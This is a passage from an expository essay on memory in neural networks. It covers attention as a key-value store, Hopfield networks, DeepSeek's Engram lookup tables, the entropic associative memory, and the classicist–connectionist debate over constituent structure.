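For example, the first two numbers of a row could stand for a person and the last two for a city. The row (1, 0, 1, 0) records that Ann lives in Lima, and (0, 1, 0, 1) records that Bob lives in Oslo. The cue (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) is a damaged version of "Ann" with no city. Its similarity to each row, measured by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, is 0.69 for Ann's and 0.15 for Bob's. With a sharpness of 10, the weights are 0.995 and 0.005, so the machine returns almost exactly Ann's row, including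 Lima.

Writing also uses weights. In a full replacement, a row with weight 0.9 keeps a tenth of its old content and takes on nine-tenths of the new, while a row with weight 0.1 changes by a tenth. Facts stay separate only if the weights are close to 0 or 1. Graves and colleagues accepted this blurring because training works by making small adjustments, and an abrupt choice of a single row would not show which way to adjust. The controller can also select rows by location. In the neural Turing machine it can move to a neighbouring row, and the differentiable neural computer tracks which rows are free and the order in which it wrote the others.

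Pineda and colleagues object that these machines are not proper declarative memories because they cannot store or recover information using a key or a cue. But in the same sentence they grant that the machines can access their tables by content. Access by content is recall from a cue, as the example of Ann shows, so the objection fails as stated.

A better objection concerns what the rows contain. The example used separate columns for people and cities, but a trained controller develops its own code, which outsiders may not be able to read. Someone could erase a row without knowing which fact it held. To add a fact, they would have to work out the code or get the controller to write the row. The table gives these machines separability when the weights are sharp, but it does not guarantee that a row has meaningful parts or that anything other than the controller can use it.

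### Attention as a table of keys and values

A transformer builds a new table of this kind for each text. In its attention layers, every token gets a key vector and a value vector, and the token the model is processing also gets a query. The model compares the query with the keys, applies the softmax, and uses the resulting weights to average the values. Burns, Fukai and Earls (2024), in *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning*, describe these steps as similarity, separation and projection, which are also the steps of a general associative memory.

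The separation step greatly reduces interference between stored pairs. In the matrix memory of the first section, with cues a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) and answers (1, 0) and (0, 1), cue a returned (1, 0.6). Attention compares a with the two keys, which gives 1 and 0.6, and a softmax with a sharpness of 10 turns these into weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the result is (0.98, 0.02). The model can do this only because the keys are still separate when the query arrives. Linear attention adds the pairs together beforehand, which keeps its memory at a fixed size, whereas softmax attention's table of keys and values grows with every token.

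Hopfield networks have developed in the same direction. The 1982 version added all its patterns to one set of connections. Modern Hopfield networks compare the current state with each stored pattern individually, use a softmax or another steep function to turn the comparisons into weights, and replace the state with the weighted average of the patterns. If the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the state is (0.7, 0.3), one step with a softmax sharpness of 10 gives (0.98, 0.02), and a second gives almost exactly (1, 0). In 2021, Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that one such softmax step is the same calculation as attention, with the state as the query and the stored patterns supplying the keys and values.

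In theory, the number of patterns that a modern Hopfield network can tell apart grows exponentially with their length. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because the network's storage also grows with every pattern added. People often cite the equivalence between these networks and attention to show that attention is a neural memory, but one could just as well say that this neural memory has become a list of records searched by similarity.

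Burns and colleagues designed a one-layer memory of this kind and gave it sequences of objects and labels. Each sequence ended with a slightly altered version of an earlier object, and the memory had to supply its label. When it picked the single best match, it was right almost every time if the vectors had at least 50 numbers, and it did as well on sequences of 1,000 tokens as on sequences of 10.

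This is why a user can teach a language model a new fact by typing it into the prompt, and remove it by deleting the sentence and rerunning the model on the edited prompt. Deleting only the keys and values for that sentence would not be enough, because in a model with many layers, the entries for later tokens already contain information from earlier ones.

### Stores of text and trained tables

A prompt has limited room, so developers often keep a larger collection of text outside the model. Another network, an embedding model, turns each passage and the user's question into vectors, and the program copies the passages with vectors nearest to the question's into the prompt. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes outside stores as editable, which lets a model keep up with new information without expensive retraining. This is probably the clearest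 case of the hybrid position, because the records are ordinary text that anyone can read, and only the search is neural.

A system can select records by more than their resemblance to the question. *Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) proposes a score with terms modelled on ACT-R. The score combines a record's relevance to the question, activation from associated cues, and a base term for how often and how recently the record has proved useful. It is higher for records from verified sources and lower for stale or contradictory ones. The paper calls the base term an engineering approximation and does not claim that human memory works this way.

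Other designers put the table inside the model and train its keys and values along with the rest of the weights. Searching millions of keys for every token would be slow, so the product-key memory that Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced in 2019 splits the query in half and compares each half with its own set of half-keys. Each pair of half-keys leads to a different value, so with 1,000 half-keys on each side, about 2,000 comparisons can search a million entries. Only the few best matches contribute to the result. The entries are discrete, but nobody assigns a fact to each one, and training determines what they hold, as in the neural Turing machine.

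### Engram: lookup by phrase

Engram, a module from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looks up its entries by address. At each token, it computes row numbers in several large tables from the last two tokens and, separately, from the last three. It then scales what the retrieved rows add to the residual stream by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those rows and the model's current state.

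This is the hash coding that Hinton and colleagues discussed in 1986. It has the weakness they described, because a misspelled name will generally lead to different rows, although Engram does treat "Apple" and "apple" as the same. But the program can identify the rows it needs as soon as it has the text, so it can fetch them in advance from cheaper memory. Cheng and colleagues found that a table of 100 billion parameters, kept outside the graphics processor, slowed a model by at most 2.8%.

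The graded part of Engram is the gate. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with questions such as "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?" In one part of the model, the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When the researchers compressed the tables heavily, the model answered Ellen Gilchrist instead of Anthony Burgess. The gate also depends on context. The sum of the squared gates for "a good" was 57 times as large in "key to a good holiday" as in "there is a good and clear reason".

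To measure the benefit, Cheng and colleagues trained two models of 26.7 billion parameters on the same text, with the same computation per token. Both were mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their subnetworks, or experts, at a time. One had fewer experts and put 5.7 billion parameters into Engram tables instead.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
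| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |

The tables helped more with reasoning than with recalling facts, which is surprising for a memory. Cheng and colleagues explain that a transformer normally uses several early layers to assemble a name like "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its tokens. A lookup does part of this work, which frees those layers for other work. In their comparison, layer 5 of the model with Engram was most similar to roughly layer 12 of the model without it. On a test of finding several planted items in a long text, the score rose from 84.2 to 97.0.

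Switching the tables off after training has a much larger effect. Cheng and colleagues' model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. Chen and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 36.8 points on PopQA, more than two-thirds of its score. These results show that the trained models depend on their tables for facts, but not that such tables are necessary for factual recall, since the model trained without them scored almost as well on TriviaQA.

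Some models barely use their tables. *Think Twice* (2026) describes two models whose gates remained almost shut, averaging at most 0.0141 after all training. The models' first layers already combined neighbouring tokens, which probably left the tables little to add. The released versions omit the tables.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *EngramEdit* that Engram's lookup depends on wording. A row in an Engram table therefore does not correspond to a single fact. The row for "of Alex" is used for both "the employer of Alex" and "the birthplace of Alex", while "Where does Alex work?" uses a different row. Changing one row to update Alex's employer may disturb other facts about Alex, and a differently worded question may still return the old employer.

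Their remedy first generates several wordings of the fact. It finds a change in the tables' output that makes the model give the new answer for all of them, then calculates the row changes that come closest to producing it. It penalizes changes more heavily in rows that many texts use. On CounterFact, a standard test of such edits, the new answer replaced the old one in 99.5% of cases, and in 97.0% when the question used unseen wording, compared with 67.1% for the best rival method. The score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8 to 85.2. Facts are therefore fairly separable, but editing one requires an optimization over many shared rows, whereas correcting a sentence in a text store means changing a word.

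### Finding the right record and using it

Search by resemblance can miss the right record even when the store contains it. Suppose a store holds "Mary sued John" and "John sued Mary", and a user asks who sued Mary. An embedding model that only added up word vectors could not tell the two sentences apart. Real embedding models partly account for word order, but they still reduce each passage to one vector and each comparison to one number. Who sued whom may affect that number less than a difference in topic or phrasing does. A passage about another lawsuit against Mary might rank above both.

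Retrieving several passages helps, because the language model can then read them and work out who sued whom. A store with named fields avoids the problem, since a request for records with Mary as the defendant excludes the case in which she was the plaintiff. But somebody has to put every fact into fields, and users have to phrase their queries using those fields. Plate's vectors would be a compromise, since a program can search them by resemblance and they still encode who did what.

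ACT-R's rules read the fields of a chunk directly, but a transformer language model must first turn the tokens of a retrieved sentence into vectors, and it computes only with those. Whether its processing responds to the sentence's constituent structure depends on how the vectors represent John, Mary and their roles. The model's weights may also encode a different version of the fact, and correcting the text store does not change them. The model may therefore answer that the wrong person sued even when the search finds the correct sentence.

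## The entropic associative memory: a table meant to have all three properties

A text store that a neural network searches keeps each fact in its own place, so it is associative and declarative but not distributed. Luis Pineda, Rafael Morales and their colleagues in Mexico designed the entropic associative memory to be associative, declarative and distributed, and to fix the failings they see in neural memories. Its objects share the cells of a fixed table, and Pineda gives it "a dual symbolic and sub-symbolic interpretation".

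### Three operations on one table

In this memory, an object is a function that gives each of n features one of m discrete values. The table has a column for each feature and a row for each value, so every object occupies one cell per column. Pineda and colleagues define three operations:

- To register an object, the memory marks its cells and leaves all earlier marks in place. The new table is the union of the old table and the object.
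- To recognize a cue, the memory checks whether the table contains it, meaning that all of the cue's cells have marks. If even one has no mark, the memory rejects the cue.
- To retrieve an object, the memory first runs the same test. If the cue passes, the memory builds an object by picking a marked cell at random in each column, favouring cells close to the cue's own value.

The fuller the columns, the less the table determines what comes out. Pineda and colleagues measure this with an entropy. If μ₁ is the number of marks in the first column, μ₂ the number in the second and so on, the entropy is

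e = (log₂ μ₁ + log₂ μ₂ + … + log₂ μₙ) / n,

where an empty column counts as zero. A table that holds one object has an entropy of 0.

Suppose there are three features, each with possible values 1, 2 and 3. Registering (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) puts marks at 1 and 2 in all three columns, so the entropy is 1 bit. The memory rejects the cue (1,1,3) because the last column has no mark at 3. But it accepts all eight combinations of 1s and 2s, including six that were never registered, such as (1,2,1).

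In general, a table accepts μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μₙ objects, which equals 2^(en). *Entropic associative memory for manuscript symbols* (Morales, Hernández and colleagues, 2022) presents this number as the memory's capacity. In one of its experiments, each table had 64 columns and 64 rows and held an average of 772 handwritten characters. Each column had about 22.6 marks, so by this count a table contained 22.6⁶⁴ objects, or roughly 10⁸⁷. Morales and colleagues see the objects that nobody stored as room for imagination and creativity. Hernández, Morales and Pineda acknowledge in *Entropic associative memory for real world images* (2024) that these objects can also be false recollections.

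Calling this number "capacity" is misleading because it counts the objects a table accepts, not the objects it can tell apart. The number is highest when every cell is marked, but such a table accepts every object, so it holds no information about which ones were stored. A table of 4,096 on-off cells holds at most 4,096 bits, while a list of 772 arbitrary objects of this size would need nearly 300,000 bits.

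This is the binding problem again, because the table doesn't record which values occurred together. The designers count this as a benefit, and it can be one. A memory for handwriting that holds a slanted 7 with a crossbar and an upright 7 without one should probably accept an upright 7 with a crossbar. But a memory that holds "Mary sued John" and "Bill sued Sally" should not accept "Mary sued Sally".

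### Rejecting what nobody stored

Pineda and colleagues want a memory to reject unfamiliar cues at once, as people do. They object that Hopfield's network always settles on some pattern or takes a long time to fail. When a program searches for a match and finds none, this shows that the object is absent only if the search was complete. The containment test needs no search because it checks only one cell per column.

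In this basic version, a rejected object was certainly never registered, because registering an object marks all its cells and no later registration removes a mark. An accepted object may never have been registered either, as (1,2,1) shows. A new handwritten 7 fails the test if just one of its features has a value that no stored 7 had. The designers can let a few features fail, which admits more 7s but also more objects that are not 7s.

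Pineda and Morales (2022), in *Weighted entropic associative memory and phonetic learning*, replaced the marks with counts of how often each cell has been used, and applied the new version to Mexican Spanish speech sounds. Retrieval now multiplies each count by the weight the cue gives to that value. For example, a column might have a count of 3 at value 1 and a count of 1 at value 2. If the cue has value 2 but allows some spread, with a weight of 0.9 on value 2 and 0.1 on value 1, the products are 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 for value 1 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 for value 2, so the retrieved object has value 2 with 75% probability. The entropy also depends on the counts, and is 0.81 bits for this column, where two plain marks would give 1 bit.

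The weighted version can also reject a cue because the counts in its cells are too low. This excludes some combinations of rare values, but it can also exclude a stored object, so a rejection no longer proves that the object is new. A neural memory can use a threshold to reject cues in much the same way, an exception that Hernández and colleagues mention. When designers use these settings, the two kinds of memory therefore differ only in degree.

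### Experiments with images

Because the table cannot take in an image directly, each experiment uses a neural network called an encoder to turn the image into a list of features, and the program rounds each feature to one of the m values. A second network, the decoder, turns retrieved features back into an image. The designers train these networks on one part of the data, fill the table with another, and draw the retrieval cues from a third.

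Pineda and colleagues began with 70,000 images of handwritten digits, 64 features and a separate table for each digit. With one row, every table accepted every cue, so precision, the share of accepted cues that showed the table's digit, was 10%, and recall, the share of that digit's cues that the table accepted, was 100%. Precision became satisfactory at 32 rows. In tables with many more rows, recall fell because new digits more often landed on unmarked cells. The average number of tables that accepted a given cue fell from ten with one row to one with 8 or 16 rows, so the tables learned to reject other digits. Tables that held two digits each performed about as well.

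The first published graphs of these results were wrong because of a programming bug. *Author Correction* (Pineda, Fuentes and Morales, 2021) replaced the graphs and toned down the text, which had described recall as "very high" and its decline as slight.

Covering the top half of each digit made the task much harder. The memory rejected many of these cues, especially when the tables held few examples. When the designers let three of the 64 features fail, the memory accepted more cues but sometimes returned a 6 for a covered 4 or 8.

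With letters and digits in 36 classes, Morales and colleagues obtained a precision of 0.887 and a recall of 0.836. A modern Hopfield network they ran on the same characters had a precision of 0.781. However, a classifier that used the encoder's features without any table had an accuracy of 0.9. The encoder had evidently done much of the sorting already, so the comparison is little help in judging what the table adds.

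Later experiments stored all classes in one table. In *Imagery in the entropic associative memory*, Pineda and Morales (2023) stored 14,000 images of clothes, shoes and bags in a 2-kilobyte table with 256 columns and 4 rows. They then used new images as cues, and a classifier labelled what the memory returned. The labels were correct for 85.7% of the cues, compared with 88.2% when the classifier worked without the table. Hernández and colleagues did the same with 12,000 colour photographs of animals and vehicles, using a table with 1,024 columns and 16 rows, and the labels were correct for 67.0% of the cues. The photographs take up 36 megabytes and the table 32 kilobytes, which Hernández and colleagues describe as a compression ratio of 1,125.

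Each cue in these tests was a complete new image, and an answer counted as correct if it belonged to the right class, so the memory did not have to recall a particular stored image. A device that returned its cues unchanged would have scored 88.2% on the clothes. The memory came close to doing that, because the designers allowed a spread of only 0.4 rows around the cue. Hernández and colleagues say that at their setting the memory most likely returns the cue itself, rounded to the table's values. The compression ratio is therefore misleading, since one would have to supply the features of any of the 12,000 photographs to retrieve it from the table. The two tests also don't show whether the memory would reject an unfamiliar kind of object, because every cue belonged to one of the ten stored classes.

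Damaged cues are a better test of recall. Pineda and Morales replaced half the pixels with random values in ten images, one per class. With a narrow spread, the memory returned an image of the right class for the coat, sandal, bag and ankle boot, and it rejected the sneaker. Without the table, the encoder and decoder got the coat and sandal wrong, but they got the trousers, pullover and dress right, where the memory had failed. The table therefore improved the result for two images and worsened it for three, though ten examples are too few to draw a conclusion from.

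A wider spread makes the results drift away from the cue. In the clothing experiment, an image of trousers retrieved a sandal, and Pineda and Morales produced chains of images by using each result as the next cue. They call these associations, but nobody had stored a link between trousers and sandals. The memory had only randomly combined feature values near the cue.

There appears to be no independent test of any version. *On the multi-objective hyperparameter optimization of the weighted entropic associative memory* (Rivera, Castellanos and Morales, 2025) reports better results for digits, characters and speech sounds from tuning the settings automatically, but Morales helped design the memory.

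### The missing cue

*Entropic Hetero-Associative Memory* (Morales and Pineda, 2024) pairs images of digits with images of letters, such as 0 with T and 1 with O, to store links between different things. Its table has a cell for every combination of a digit feature, its value, a letter feature and its value. With 64 features and 16 values on each side, the table has just over a million cells, and each pair of images adds to 4,096 of them.

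When the memory gets a digit as a cue, it adds up the parts of the large table that belong to the digit's feature values. The result is an ordinary table of letter features. In the earlier experiments, the cue showed which cell to favour in each column, but a digit doesn't show which cell to favour in a column of letter features. Morales and Pineda call this the missing cue problem.

For example, suppose letters have two features, and the memory has stored the same digit with two versions of a letter, (1,1) and (2,2). The digit leads to a table in which each column contains both values. If the memory picks a value at random from each column, half the time it will produce (1,2) or (2,1), which mix the two versions.

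Morales and Pineda tried three ways of choosing. The first picks at random, weighted by the counts. The second draws 128 candidates this way, uses each as a cue in the reverse direction and keeps the one whose result is closest to the original cue. The third also changes the candidates step by step to improve that match, which means trying about 800 more.

| Method | Precision, digit to letter | Precision, letter to digit | Running time per round of testing |
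|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.35 | 3 minutes |
| Best of 128 candidates | 0.58 | 0.52 | 1.9 hours |
| Candidates plus search | 0.59 | 0.60 | 12.8 hours |

The last row used a table filled with all the pairs set aside for storage, while the other two used tables filled with 32% of them, so the search may not account for all of the final improvement. Guessing among ten classes would be right about 10% of the time, so the table clearly holds information about which digits go with which letters. This is the best evidence of what the table itself can contribute, because here the cue does not contain the answer.

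Morales and Pineda also tested recognition with equal numbers of correct and mismatched pairs. At the best setting, precision was about 65% and recall about 70%, which implies that the memory accepted about 38% of the mismatched pairs and rejected 30% of the correct ones. Rejection needed no search, but it was not very reliable.

Morales and Pineda (2025) kept the same three methods in *The missing cue problem in hetero associative memory retrieval*. In the earlier paper, they suggested that context may supply the missing cue when people remember something. This is plausible, but they have not yet built it into the memory.

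Apart from an upper limit on its counts, the large table is also the matrix memory with which neural associative memories began. One can write each digit as 1,024 numbers, with a 1 for the value that each feature has and a 0 for every other value, and do the same for each letter. Storing a pair then adds the outer product of its two vectors to the table, and selecting the letter features amounts to multiplying this matrix by the cue. Pineda and Morales maintain that theirs is not a neural network, because they interpret its contents as functions that represent objects and not as vectors in a geometric space, but the arithmetic is the same under either interpretation.

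### In what sense the table is declarative

Pineda and Morales call a memory declarative if it stores and retrieves information by acting directly on the medium, using very simple procedures that always finish and involve no search. They contrast this with memories that need training. But the original complaint was that neural networks cannot hold symbolic structure, which this definition does not mention. The matrix memory meets the definition, since storing a fact takes one addition and recalling it takes one multiplication. Morales and colleagues also note that some associative memories in the neural-network tradition retrieve information without searching. Morales and Pineda acknowledge, however, that the best method for paired images does involve a search.

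Of the three requirements for declarative memory, the table comes closest to meeting constituent structure. An object has parts, and the recognition test checks them one by one. With columns for agent, verb and patient, the table could hold "John loves Mary" and reject "Mary loves John". But if it held both, it would also accept "John loves John". Each value comes from a fixed list, so "Bill knows that John loves Mary" would fit only if the whole inner sentence had its own row, which would not represent the sentence's parts. Pineda and colleagues leave composite concepts for later work. Pineda and Morales say that the functions have a propositional character but are not expressions of an internal language. That description is fair, but it means the memory is also open to Fodor and Pylyshyn's critique, which its designers use against neural networks.

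The table does not provide separability. The objects (1,1,2) and (2,2,1) leave the same marks as (1,1,1) and (2,2,2), so nobody can tell from the table which pair it holds. Deleting one object can also damage another. If the table also held (1,2,2), erasing the marks of (1,1,1) would remove the first value of (1,2,2) too. In the weighted version, subtracting 1 from each of an object's cells undoes its registration exactly, but this requires a separate copy of the object, as in a matrix memory.

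Pineda and Morales regard this lack of separate records as a strength. They argue that people also hold a vast number of memories they cannot inspect until a suitable cue brings one to mind, and that some of what comes to mind never happened. This is a reasonable case for the table as a model of human recall, but it does not make the table declarative in the sense of the dilemma, because people can also correct a single fact once they learn it is wrong.

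Another objection is that the system relies on neural networks to turn images into features and back. Pineda and Morales call these networks "scaffolding", and Pineda and colleagues say that some other kind of computation could do the same job. The table is a separate module, and it can take in a new object in one step without retraining. But the encoder determines the features, and therefore which objects overlap and which cues the memory rejects. The features are also numbers with no assigned meaning.

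In 2021, Pineda and colleagues called the images and the individual lists of features declarative, but called the table of overlaid objects "a sub-symbolic structure". In 2023, Pineda and Morales described the contents of the table as both symbolic and distributed. The earlier description seems more accurate. Each object is explicit before it enters the table, and whatever the memory returns is also explicit, but objects in the table are no more separate than the facts in a matrix of weights.

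## Does structure that is only recoverable count as symbolic structure?

Like the objects in the entropic table, the parts of a sentence can merge in a tensor product. Suppose John is (1, 1), Mary is (1, −1), the agent role is (1, 2) and the patient role is (2, −1). Binding John to the agent role and Mary to the patient role, then adding the results, gives a matrix for "John loves Mary" with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3). None of the four original vectors appears in it as a row or column. But multiplying the matrix by the agent's unbinding vector, (0.2, 0.4), gives exactly John's vector, (1, 1).

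John may be a part of this pattern, or it may only be possible to work out from the pattern that John is the agent. Classicists and connectionists argued about this distinction through the 1990s because Fodor and Pylyshyn's conditions for a Classical system require that representations have parts and that processes respond to those parts.

### Can absent parts have effects?

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, quotes their stipulation that one expression is a Classical constituent of another only if the first occurs whenever the second does. Anyone who writes "John loves Mary" also writes "John", so a machine that reads the sentence can react to that word. The matrix above does not contain John's vector. Unbinding the agent would produce the vector, but until that happens the vector does not exist and cannot cause anything. Fodor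 and McLaughlin conclude that no process acting on the matrix can respond to John's vector, and that Smolensky confuses having constituent structure with representing it.

They also object that any vector is the sum of infinitely many pairs of vectors, so nothing singles out the pair that involves John and Mary. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, answers that written sentences raise the same problem, since one could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A Classical machine avoids this only because it is designed to treat spaces as boundaries. A tensor product network is likewise designed with particular role vectors that determine how it takes patterns apart.

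Smolensky replies to the argument about causes by comparing the parts of a pattern to the notes of a chord. The air carries one complex wave, but each note still has its own effects, since a listener can pick it out. Tetzlaff (2006) finds the comparison misleading in *Bee-ing There*, a dissertation arguing that honeybees have a kind of language of thought. Sound waves pass through one another unchanged, so all the notes are present in the chord, but a network can produce the matrix without ever producing John's vector.

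This difference seems less important than Tetzlaff suggests. A loudspeaker playing a recorded chord makes a single complicated movement, and a listener can hear the notes without anyone producing them separately. The ear responds to a property of the whole wave, which is how strongly it vibrates at each frequency. Similarly, multiplying the matrix by (0.2, 0.4) gives John's vector, and a process can respond to this property of the matrix even if that vector is nowhere in the network. For example, multiplying the matrix on the right by another with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, −0.8) gives rows (3, 1) and (1, −3), which is the pattern for "Mary loves John". The same multiplication swaps agent and patient in any sentence of this form without producing either person's vector along the way.

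Smolensky (2012), in *Symbolic functions from neural computation*, extends this to every function built by combining a few basic operations on trees, such as taking a branch or joining two trees. A network can compute any such function in one linear step, however many operations it combines. Smolensky says that the network computes symbolic functions, "but not by symbolic computation". He accepts that the machine does not manipulate the meaningful patterns, but says it can still compute the right function. The theorem requires infinitely long vectors to cover trees of any depth, so a real network can compute these functions only for trees up to a limited depth.

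### Concatenation and recovery

In *Compositionality and the Explanation of Cognitive Processes*, Van Gelder (1989) named the two kinds of structure at issue. A representation has concatenative compositionality if it contains an instance of each of its parts, as a written sentence contains its words. It has functional compositionality if there are general and reliable procedures for building it from its parts and recovering them.

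His example of a code that is only functionally compositional uses a method that the logician Kurt Gödel invented for turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the sign for "not" has the number 3 and the sentence P has the number 5. The number for "not P" is then

2³ × 3⁵ = 8 × 243 = 1944.

Repeated division recovers the parts, 3 and 5, because 1944 can be divided evenly three times by 2 and the result can then be divided five times by 3. But the numeral "1944" does not contain a 3 or a 5. Van Gelder adds that every 5 has a flat top and nothing in "1944" does.

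Without the word "general", this definition would include even the codebook in which 17 stands for "cats chase dogs", since looking up 17 recovers the words. The codebook is not general because it needs a new entry for every new sentence, whereas the procedure for Gödel's numbers works on formulas that nobody has written before.

Even so, a recoverable code meets only Fodor and Pylyshyn's first condition, and only on a generous reading. The second requires the system's own processes to use the structure. Van Gelder thought that networks had a basis for such processes, because patterns built in grammatically similar ways tend to be close together, but he admitted that connectionists had scarcely begun to devise them.

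### Passive sentences without unpacking

Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, is a network that learns a recoverable code. In the version David Chalmers used, 39 input units hold three patterns of 13 numbers each and feed a middle layer of 13 units, which feeds 39 output units. Backpropagation adjusts the weights until the output repeats the input. All the information has to pass through the middle layer, so its 13 activations become a compressed code for the three patterns. The first half of the network then works as an encoder and the second half as a decoder. Because the code is as long as each of the original patterns, it can be one of the three inputs in another round, which lets the network compress a tree level by level.

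Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, describes an experiment, first published in 1990, that tested whether another network could use these codes directly. With five choices each for subject, verb and object, he formed 125 active sentences, like "John loves Michael", and their 125 passives, like "Michael is loved by John". He trained the RAAM on all 250 sentences until it could decode every one. He then trained a second network, with 13 input, 13 middle and 13 output units, on 75 randomly chosen pairs to turn the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. When Chalmers gave it the codes for the other 50 active sentences, the RAAM decoded all 50 outputs as the correct passives. Turning passives into actives also worked for every test sentence.

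To change a word in a compressed computer file, a program usually has to unpack the file, edit the text and pack it again. If networks had to decode compressed sentences in the same way before using them, the processing would still operate on explicit parts, and the compressed code would only store them. Chalmers accepts that such a system would essentially be an implementation of symbol processing. But his second network operated on compressed sentences without decoding them, so he regards it as a counterexample to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that processes can respond to structure only if the parts are explicitly there.

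The counterexample nearly succeeds. If the network had simply memorized 75 pairs, it could not have gotten the other 50 right. Some doubt remains about the second network's middle layer. Its 13 units are enough to hold a separate code for each of the three words, so training may have taught the network to unpack the sentence after all, in a code of its own. The test scores do not show whether it did.

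The experiment is much weaker evidence about how widely networks can do this. The training set contained 60% of all the possible sentences, and Chalmers says that people can learn the passive without hearing more than half of them. It also included every word in every position. Each name was the subject of 25 possible active sentences, and a random training set would include about 15 of them. The test sentences were therefore new combinations of words in familiar positions. They do not show what the network would do with a name as an object if that name had appeared only as a subject in training, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by systematicity.

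Chalmers trained the RAAM itself on all 250 sentences, so this experiment did not test it on new ones. When he trained it on only a random sample, it had limited success with the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to the codes he chose for individual words and reports 100% generalization with different codes. A RAAM that can't encode and decode sentences outside its training set lacks the general procedures that functional compositionality requires. Tensor products have these procedures by design, as long as the roles are linearly independent.

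Even perfect scores would not have satisfied Fodor and McLaughlin, because they want an explanation of systematicity and someone could just as easily wire a network to be unsystematic. Chalmers replies that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He thinks connectionists have identified a property that makes networks systematic but still need to explain why normal development produces networks with that property.

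Guarini objects that Fodor and McLaughlin are attacking networks in general. If a network represents sentences by binding any of its fillers to any of its roles, then it can represent "Jill loves Jack" whenever it can represent "Jack loves Jill". This seems a fair answer, since Aizawa showed that Classical theory also needs a particular kind of grammar to rule out systems that can represent only one of the two.

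### Is a successful network a mere implementation?

If a network responds to structure, a Classicist can still say that it only implements a symbol system. Chalmers finds a flaw in how Fodor and Pylyshyn reached this position. They argue that networks with one node per idea lack constituent structure, and then that spreading each idea over many units changes nothing. This argument makes no exception for networks that implement symbol systems, so if it were sound, even a network simulating a Turing machine would have no constituent structure, which both sides agree is false. Chalmers concludes that the step from single nodes to distributed patterns must be wrong.

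Whether a network that responds to structure is an implementation depends on how "implementation" is defined. Guarini proposes that a lower-level account implements a higher-level one if the higher-level account by itself completely and precisely describes how the system changes from step to step. A Pascal program fits this definition because one can work out everything it will do without knowing the machine code that runs it. A tensor product network does not fit if its steps cannot be matched with operations on separate symbols.

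The networks Smolensky described in 1988 do not fit the definition either, because symbolic descriptions of them are only approximate. Fodor and McLaughlin answer that lower-level descriptions are often more precise without discrediting higher-level ones, and that chemistry would remain legitimate even if nobody could reduce it to quantum mechanics. Guarini accepts this but thinks it misses how Smolensky's networks differ from Classical systems. The symbolic description of a Classical program predicts everything the program does on faultless hardware, whereas the symbolic description of one of Smolensky's networks would be incomplete even if every unit worked perfectly.

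Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. One reason they give is that neurons are slow. Researchers have estimated that a mental process lasting less than a second can have at most about 100 steps in a row. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in that time, so they can't be repeatedly taking 1 from one number and adding it to the other, which would need a million steps. Even if the true limit were 10 or 100 times higher, many procedures that work on paper would be impossible for a brain.

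Chater and Oaksford's other main example is damage. They point out that spreading a symbol system's registers over physical space, as Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested, would protect the contents but wouldn't explain the kind of mistakes that damage causes. If similar things have similar patterns, a damaged pattern for one fruit may come out as another fruit, such as an apricot. With arbitrary codes, there is no reason for the wrong answer to be related in meaning to the right one. This is a good reason to treat at least some facts about implementation as psychological evidence, though a Classicist could also give similar symbols similar codes.

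Chalmers argues more generally that implementing a Classical account of sentence structure is not the same as implementing a Classical theory of the mind. He imagines two behaviourists telling the first cognitive psychologists that their theories must either ignore conditioning or merely implement behaviourism. Chalmers thinks compositionality, like conditioning, is real but only a small part of psychology. Perception, categorization and association, for example, seem to depend on it much less.

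Aydede rejects the assumption that a network is interesting only if it is not a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments from systematicity and productivity support their two conditions for a Classical system, but do not show that a complex representation must physically contain its parts. Aydede notes that Fodor and McLaughlin do not really argue for this requirement either, apart from asking how else a process could respond to structure. He concludes that if networks with merely recoverable parts meet both conditions, they are languages of thought of a new kind. He leaves open whether any existing network does so.

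Van Gelder would reply that Classicists did commit themselves to more than this, because Fodor and Pylyshyn meant both conditions literally. He seems right about what they claimed in 1988, but Aydede seems right about how much of that claim their arguments support.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

Guarini holds that if tensor products turn out to be the true architecture of the mind, there is no language of thought, whereas Aydede would say that we had discovered how the language of thought works. They could agree about every activation and output of the network, so their disagreement is about what to call it. A Classicist can therefore always count a network's success as an implementation of a classical architecture, which may help explain why, according to *On being systematically connectionist*, no major Classicist had conceded in print by 1994 that a network explained systematicity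 in a non-classical way.

Fodor and McLaughlin's definition of a constituent is also partly a matter of terminology, as changing the role vectors shows. If the agent is (1, 0) and the patient (0, 1), with John and Mary as before, "John loves Mary" has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Its first column is John's vector and its second is Mary's, so the parts are explicit. Multiplying this matrix by a fixed matrix turns it into the earlier pattern, with rows (3, 1) and (−1, 3), and another fixed matrix turns it back. Any linear operation on one pattern therefore has an exact counterpart for the other, so it would be odd to say that one network thinks about John and the other only encodes him.

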